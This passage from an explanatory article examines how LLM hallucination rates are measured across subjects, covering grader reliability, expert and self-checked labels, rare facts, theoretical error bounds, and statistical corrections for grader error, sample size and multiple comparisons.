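| HalluHard grader with students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
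| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader did best on the harder question of support, though it beat OpenAI's model by only about four claims. SAFE did worse partly because it had too little text to work with, which was the problem in half of the cases where it was wrong about support and HalluHard's grader was right. For example, one claim was about how leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, affect a rare particle decay. The cited review discusses this, but the search snippets that SAFE saw did not.

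These percentages don't correct for chance. Two graders who each failed 80% of claims at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If that was the split, 87.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.62, and the students' 92.5% gives about 0.77. With an even split, the values would be 0.76 and 0.85. So the students' labels are more consistent than the grader's by a wider margin than the percentages suggest.

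Most disagreements about support were about how closely a claim had to match its source. In one case, a model advised teachers to guide struggling pupils with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" and cited Carol Dweck's book on how people respond to difficulty. HalluHard's grader failed the claim because the book doesn't contain those sample questions. OpenAI's model and the students passed it as a fair paraphrase. The two students had disagreed with each other in the same way on other claims, because one required the source's own terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

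The grader's strictness about references also caused errors. It rejected a real physics education article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of the 637–645 in the publisher's record. HalluHard's rate gives a wrong page number the same weight as an invented article, though few readers would put the two in the same category.

For law, one person reviewed 100 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about support. The reviewer knew what the grader had decided, which may have encouraged agreement. In one case, the grader accepted a claim that a ruling about the trade mark "Fish-Fri" set out a general test for puns in brand names. The reviewer rejected the claim because the ruling dealt with that name and the model had extended it into a general test. Fan and colleagues report no comparable check for coding or for medicine, where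 HalluHard's rates without search were among the highest.

OpenAI's figure for SimpleQA looks much better, with only two disagreements in 300 graded replies. But in the check of the third trainer's work, the same kind of grader was wrong about 15 of the 56 answers it marked incorrect, or 27%. The two results are compatible because the 300 replies included 100 of each grade, and therefore many real errors. The trainer got nearly everything right, so a few grading mistakes made up a large share of the apparent errors. As models improve, grading mistakes will make up a larger share of their apparent errors too.

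Jackson and colleagues give no agreement figure for the grader they chose, so readers can't estimate how many of AA-Omniscience's "incorrect" grades a person would overturn.

### A biography checked by its subject

Asking about something the labeller knows at first hand can give a more reliable standard. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models to write his biography. He is a software researcher at KTH, a Swedish university, and isn't widely known, so the models could not rely on thousands of web pages about him. He read every biography and counted the false statements.

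Monperrus can reject a false claim about himself without having to prove that no record supports it. An outside checker who read that he had been a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University might find no record of it and have to call the claim unverifiable, but Monperrus knows that he was at TU Darmstadt. He could also reject an invented interest in photography, which a public document is unlikely to refute.

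Of the 33 models in Monperrus's full results, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten. Errors are counted per biography, regardless of length, and the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5-nano made no errors, but its reply was the shortest and so had the least room for them. One further model replied that there was no widely recognised person by that name, which Monperrus accepts as true, though the reply gave no information about him.

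Labellers who know all the facts can still disagree about how many false claims an answer contains. If a model gives the wrong university and the wrong year for someone's doctorate, a labeller could reasonably record one false claim or two. The paper reports eight errors for GPT-4 in its text but seven in its results table.

Monperrus also tested whether models could mark the biographies for errors. He gave five models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. He scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged errors that were real) and recall (the share of real errors that the model flagged). GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93. Gemini's flags were almost always right, but it missed one error in eight.

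Checking for errors on a list is much easier than finding them without one. A grader that relies on the list can't detect a fabrication that Monperrus hasn't already seen, and new models will produce new ones. Gemini 3 Pro, the best grader, made four errors in its own biography of him.

Few subjects have a grader who knows the facts as well as Monperrus knows his own biography. Nobody knows all of tax law that well, and results from one biography are weak evidence of how a model performs in medicine. The method is most useful for checking other graders, because it tests them on claims already known to be true or false.

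### Experts and automatic scores

The nearest equivalent in a professional field is an expert. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that experts should help build a test from the start, not just review the answers at the end. Their evidence comes from an experiment that went wrong.

The researchers prepared 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material, and a physician supplied the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, answered the same questions. A program then gave the human and model answers a hallucination score based on features such as how many factual claims they made and how often they referred to evidence.

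In politics, the expert's answers scored better than the model's (9.2 against 11.0, where lower is better). In medicine, the physician's answers scored considerably worse than GPT-3.5's. By the program's measure, the physician made about three times as many factual claims, and cited no evidence for them. The model often mentioned recognised treatments and medical knowledge, which improved its score.

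When Norman and colleagues asked the physician what source he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school". Doctors don't normally cite sources when they talk to patients. They also say things like "it's possible you have" a condition while they wait for tests, and the program treated such language as speculation.

The physician's answers were supposed to define the truth, so a score that rates them as more hallucinated than the model's doesn't measure truth. This is strong evidence against this particular score, but weaker evidence that experts have to be involved from the beginning, because Norman and colleagues didn't compare the test with a version that involved experts earlier. A program that checked each claim against medical literature might have avoided the problem without changing who wrote the questions. The study also relied on only one physician.

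Specialists often charge several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues argue that many teams can reuse the same expert answers on each new model, so the cost per test falls over time. This argument is persuasive for anatomy but less so for voting rules or tax thresholds, which someone has to check again whenever the law changes. A public set of questions can also end up in the models' training data.

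### When labellers agree and are still wrong

High agreement shows that labellers apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may be a bad one. For example, both of Sadi and colleagues' raters misgraded the same 19 requests for missing information. Similarly, Norman and colleagues' program would wrongly give the physician the same poor score every time it ran.

Labellers can also rely on the same source. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. If Wikipedia has the wrong birth year for a minor painter, two labellers who consult it will agree on the wrong year, and a third who consults it will confirm their answer. Wei and colleagues required sources from at least two websites for each question. This helps, but many websites copy their facts from Wikipedia.

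Using several models to look for bad labels has a similar limit. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers removed unverifiable statements from existing fact-checking tests, then used four models to flag suspicious labels. Five of the paper's authors checked the models' reasoning by hand. They corrected the errors and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set. This takes much less work than rereading everything, but if all four models make the same factual error, they will probably not flag a label that repeats it.

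A better test of validity is to give labellers claims whose status is already known. These could include invented concepts, facts about the labeller's own life, and answers from an expert who has checked them. Passing most of the true claims and failing most of the false ones is some reason to trust a labeller in that subject, at least on similar claims, whereas agreement with another labeller is not enough by itself.

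### Which subjects are hardest to label

No study described here measured agreement in the same way across many subjects. Fan and colleagues' figures for support are close, at 87.9% in research and 86% in law, but they came from different procedures. The kinds of claim each subject contains are a better guide than these figures.

Software claims are probably the easiest to check when the question is narrow, such as whether a function exists, because a labeller can look it up or run the code. As Norman and colleagues point out, voting rules also have a single legal answer, provided the question names the state and the date. In law more generally, it is fairly easy to establish that a case exists but much harder to decide whether it supports a proposition, as the "Fish-Fri" ruling shows. Research papers pose the same difficulty, and many are behind paywalls.

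Medical diagnoses may be the hardest claims to judge. Before any tests, a patient's joint pain and morning stiffness could have several causes, and a good doctor might name more than one. Norman and colleagues accept that the reference answer should sometimes reflect this uncertainty. A labeller given only one reference diagnosis would mark other reasonable ones as false, and the hallucination rate would then partly measure disagreement among doctors.

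## When a difference between subjects is real

Models make more false statements in some subjects than in others. The best-documented cause is that some facts appear rarely in the training data. Models also make errors when the facts have changed recently or the answer is an exact identifier, such as a case number. However, a measured gap can come from the test itself if the subjects have different mixes of questions or too few questions, or if the grader makes more mistakes in one subject.

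### Rare facts

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 research papers in eight disciplines. AI companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in that data. Highly cited papers did appear more often in Google results and in two large public collections of training text.

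For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, so about 32 times as many citations would lower a 90% error rate to roughly 50%.

These rates count missing authors as well as invented ones, but the trend with citations was the same when Zhong and colleagues counted only invented names. The prompt also didn't let the models abstain, and a chatbot that can say "I don't know" would probably invent fewer names.

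Discipline mattered much less. Materials science and chemistry had the highest error rates, and computer science and physics the lowest, but once the analysis controlled for citations and a few other features of each paper, discipline explained only about 2% of the remaining variation. This fits the small experiment by Fan and colleagues, which found no clear dependence on subject.

Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o four possible author lists for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for chance. The score fell when the wrong lists included real collaborators of the first author, but it stayed well above chance. The model therefore often had some knowledge that it couldn't produce unaided. A multiple-choice test could thus show a much smaller gap between subjects than open questions would.

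### A lower bound from facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues extend a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to give a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out. No rule implies that it was 1977, so a model has to learn the date through repetition.

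The bound depends on the singleton rate:

singleton rate = questions that appear exactly once with an answer / all training examples

Suppose the training data has ten statements about birthdays. Six give Albert Einstein's, two give a minor politician's, and two people have one statement each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once, called singletons, estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Here, about 20% of further birthday questions would concern people who are absent from the training data. A model that answers those questions can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The singletons are used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, and the model may well get the singletons themselves right.

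With at least 99% probability, Kalai and colleagues' bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training data. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the bound is about 18%. With one million examples, it falls to about 8% because the third term rises to nearly 12 percentage points.

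The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Breaking the calibration assumption, however, can reduce errors. The first stage of training tends to produce a calibrated model, but later training can teach it to abstain, which can bring its error rate below the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), researchers deliberately miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and its hallucination rate fell.

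If law has more one-off facts than medicine, the theory predicts more errors in law from a model that has had only the first stage of training. It can't predict the size of the gap in a finished product, because the product can abstain or search. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the 2023 result guarantees nothing when the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. In practice, outsiders also can't count the one-off facts in a commercial model's training data.

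### Exact identifiers and recent changes

A model can know a source well and still get its number wrong. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found that as citation counts rose, a model learned to recall titles and first authors first. Journal names and numbers needed far more repetition, and the model hardly learned publication years. A test that asks for section numbers in law and names in history could therefore show a large gap between the subjects even if the model knew both equally well.

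In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to match phrases in hospital discharge summaries to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. Without a search step, 11% to 19% of the codes that the models produced did not exist in the current American edition. Some were invented, and others had been withdrawn or came from another country's edition.

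Checking only whether a code exists would miss most of the errors. When Born and colleagues marked the phrases for Claude Opus 4.6, 14% of its codes didn't exist, but about 55% were wrong. Giving the models a list of candidate codes nearly eliminated nonexistent codes, but the models still often chose the wrong code or missed a phrase.

Born and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a medical concept appeared in discharge summaries and how often models invented its code. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on rare papers, because the study didn't measure how often each code appeared in training data. A common concept can have a rare code, since doctors often write "hypertension" without typing its code beside it.

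A true answer can also become false, as happened with the withdrawn codes. A model that learned last year's tax threshold will give the wrong figure this year, and the old figure may still appear on far more web pages than the new one. Facts about anatomy change much less. But the effect on a particular test may be small. Jackson and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience first became answerable in 2025.

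### Different mixes of questions

Suppose a model gets 30% of rare facts and 5% of common facts wrong in both law and medicine. If 80% of the legal questions and 20% of the medical ones concern rare facts, the error rates are

law: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

medicine: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The subjects appear to differ by 15 points, even though the model handles each kind of fact equally well in both.

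The remedy is to calculate the rates for rare and common facts separately, then combine them with the same weights in each subject. With equal weights, both rates are 17.5%. Zhong and colleagues did something similar by drawing up to 100 papers from each discipline at each of 13 citation levels. The sampled papers still averaged 601 citations in computer science and 266 in materials science. But physics averaged only 297 and had one of the lowest error rates, so citations don't explain the whole ranking.

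Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when one group is small. If the test has 100 questions per subject, the 17.5% for medicine depends heavily on 20 rare facts, and its margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 7 for law.

The weights given to rare and common facts can also decide which subject looks worse. Suppose the error rates are 40% on rare facts and 2% on common ones in law, and 25% and 10% in medicine. With equal weights, law looks worse (21% against 17.5%). If only 20% of the questions concern rare facts, medicine looks worse (13% against 9.6%). No mix is correct for every purpose, so it helps to publish the separate rates.

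The unadjusted rate is sometimes more useful. If 80% of a lawyer's own questions concern obscure rulings, the lawyer should expect an error rate of 25%. The reweighted rate shows whether the model handles legal facts worse than equally well-known medical ones.

### Too few questions

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate r measured on n questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 143 per topic. For a measured rate of 30%, that gives a margin of error of 7.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. The 600 public questions average 14 per topic, which raises the margin to about 24 points. If the full set were split evenly among the six subjects, each would have 1,000 questions and a margin of under 3 points.

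The margin of error for a difference between two subjects is larger than for either rate alone, because both rates are uncertain. With 143 questions per subject, two rates near 30% need to differ by about 11 points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Running the same questions again doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because a different set of 143 tax questions could still give a different result.

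Splitting errors by wording leaves even less data. A 30% error rate on 143 questions is about 43 errors. If three quarters of them have no hedge, the margin on that share is 13 points. With 14 questions, there would be only about four errors to split. The formula also wrongly gives a margin of zero when the count is zero. If a model produces no hedged fabrications in 143 questions, the true rate could still be about 2%.

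Long answers look as if they solve the problem, because each one supplies many claims. Fan and colleagues drew up to 1,500 claims per subject from only 100 conversations. Claims from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together, though, so they carry less information than the same number of separate questions. The effective number is

effective number = claims / (1 + (claims per conversation − 1) × correlation)

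With 15 claims per conversation and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same conversation, the 1,500 claims provide about as much information as 395 independent ones. The margin of error on a rate of 45% grows from 2.5 percentage points to 4.9.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose model A gets 150 of 500 legal questions wrong and model B gets 125 wrong. If each had answered a different set of questions, the difference of 5 points would have a margin of error of 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

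Now suppose both models answered the same 500 questions. Both were wrong on 105, only A was wrong on 45, and only B was wrong on 20. Only the 65 questions where one model was right and the other wrong help show which is better. The margin of error based on those 65 is about 3.1 points, so the same 5-point difference is now unlikely to be chance.

Pairing doesn't work the same way for comparing law with medicine, because a legal question has no medical counterpart. It can still show whether the gap between the two subjects is larger for one model than for another.

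### Grader errors

Two numbers describe how well a grader detects false answers. Sensitivity is the share of false answers that it marks as false. Specificity is the share of true answers that it passes. The rate it reports combines false answers it caught with true answers it wrongly failed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

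true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. (They estimate the rate of correct answers, so their sensitivity is the specificity here, and the reverse.)

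Suppose a grader marks 12% of answers as false in both law and medicine:

| Subject | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 12% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |
| Medicine | 12% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 12.8% |

The true rates differ by more than four points, but the observed rates don't show this. The same grader could also produce a false difference. If the true rate were 10% in both subjects, it would report 13.5% in law and 9.8% in medicine.

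When most answers are true, the corrected rate depends far more on the grader's specificity than on its sensitivity. Raising the law grader's specificity from 0.95 to 0.96 would move the corrected rate from 8.2% to 9.3%, while an equal increase in sensitivity would move it by only 0.1 percentage points.

Estimating these two numbers requires a sample of answers that people have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the procedure on another task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, using 164 pairs that people had labelled. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, for a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, for a specificity of 0.968. A sensitivity based on 70 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the final rate has to include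 that uncertainty.

Each subject needs its own labelled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with two model graders on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The figures below are sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than chance:

| Grader | Subject | Grading Gemma 3 12B | Grading Qwen 2.5 7B |
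|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both graders did worse in biology, particularly on Gemma 3's answers. The correction divides by a measure of the grader's accuracy, so when that measure is 0.18, any error in the numerator grows more than fivefold. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single shared estimate of the grader's accuracy, one comparison showed the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Correcting scores with an estimate from another subject or model can therefore be worse than leaving them uncorrected.

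A grader may also do better on some wordings than others. Suppose 75 of a model's 100 false answers are confident and 25 are hedged. If the grader more often accepts falsehoods that are stated plainly and fluently, it might catch 70% of the confident ones and 95% of the hedged ones. It would then report about 53 confident and 24 hedged fabrications, understating both the number of confident fabrications and their share of the total (69% instead of 75%). A subject in which models rarely hedge would look safer than it is. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for confident and hedged answers solves this, but requires more labels.

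### Combining human and model labels

Human labels are expensive, so it matters which answers people check. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten true and ten false answers to get a first estimate of the grader's accuracy, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In the law example, with 1,000 graded answers and human labels for 100 true and 100 false ones, the corrected rate of 8.2% has a margin of about 5.2 points. Labelling 180 true and 20 false answers would reduce the margin to about 4.4 points. But the researcher can't know in advance which answers are false, so finding enough of them may take extra work.

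PPI++, a newer method, starts from the human labels and uses the model grader to adjust them:

combined rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other answers − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose people check 200 random answers and find that 10% are false. The grader marks 13% of those answers as false but only 12% of the rest, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average. The method therefore lowers the estimate by λ times the one-point difference. If λ is 0.6, the estimate falls to 9.4%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is close to zero when the grader is poor.

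Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of false answers from the full test, whereas PPI++ can be biased. PPI++ did better in Fiedler's simulations because it doesn't divide by a number that may be close to zero. The disagreement is mostly about whether a grader is equally accurate everywhere, and the biology results suggest that it often isn't across subjects. If people can label a random sample in each subject, PPI++ seems the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when they have had to seek out extra false answers.

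### Many comparisons

Six subjects can be paired in 15 ways, and 42 topics in 861. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 43 of the topic comparisons would look significant even if no topics differed.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It guards against even one false finding, but it also misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, or the expected share of reported differences that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with k × 0.05 / (number of comparisons). It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of 15:

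| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0133 | No |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | No |

All five would pass without a correction, and only the first would pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033.

Comparisons between subjects overlap, because the same legal answers are used to compare law with medicine and with software. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover every kind of overlap, but the guarantee for a variant called eBH does. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) use eBH in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a study of automated searches for patterns in models' behaviour. Without a correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns found were false. eBH lowered this to around the 10% target, but the searches found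 36% fewer real patterns on average. Researchers can reduce that loss by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results.

### A specimen table

The hypothetical results below are for one model that was asked 2,000 questions in each subject, with the same mix of rare and common facts. It abstained on the questions not shown. The sensitivity and specificity columns give counts from a random sample that people checked by hand, and the last column is a share of all 2,000 questions.

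| Subject | Wording | Answers | Graded false | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Confident | 1,400 | 280 | 36/40 (90%) | 190/200 (95%) | 12.4% ± 3.0 |
| Law | Hedged | 300 | 150 | 38/40 (95%) | 38/40 (95%) | 7.5% ± 1.5 |
| Medicine | Confident | 1,400 | 224 | 32/40 (80%) | 196/200 (98%) | 12.6% ± 3.0 |
| Medicine | Hedged | 200 | 100 | 38/40 (95%) | 38/40 (95%) | 5.0% ± 1.1 |
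| Software | Confident | 1,400 | 154 | 18/20 (90%) | 196/200 (98%) | 7.2% ± 2.2 |
| Software | Hedged | 200 | 60 | 19/20 (95%) | 57/60 (95%) | 2.8% ± 1.0 |

The grader marked 280 of the 1,400 confident answers in law as false, or 20%. The correction lowers this to 17.6% of the confident answers, or 12.4% of all the questions.

Before correction, the confident error rate was 14.0% in law and 11.2% in medicine. With a margin of about 2 points on that difference, law would have looked clearly worse. After correction the two rates are almost the same, because the grader marked more true answers wrong in law and missed more false ones in medicine. The other five differences between subjects with the same wording all pass the Benjamini–Hochberg test, including the higher rate of hedged fabrications in law than in medicine.

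The margins are wide for a test with 2,000 questions per subject because they include the uncertainty in the grader's accuracy. For confident fabrications in law, the 240 hand-checked answers alone would give a margin of about 3.3 points, so adding the model's grades with the Rogan–Gladen correction narrows it very little. PPI++ would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points with the same labels.
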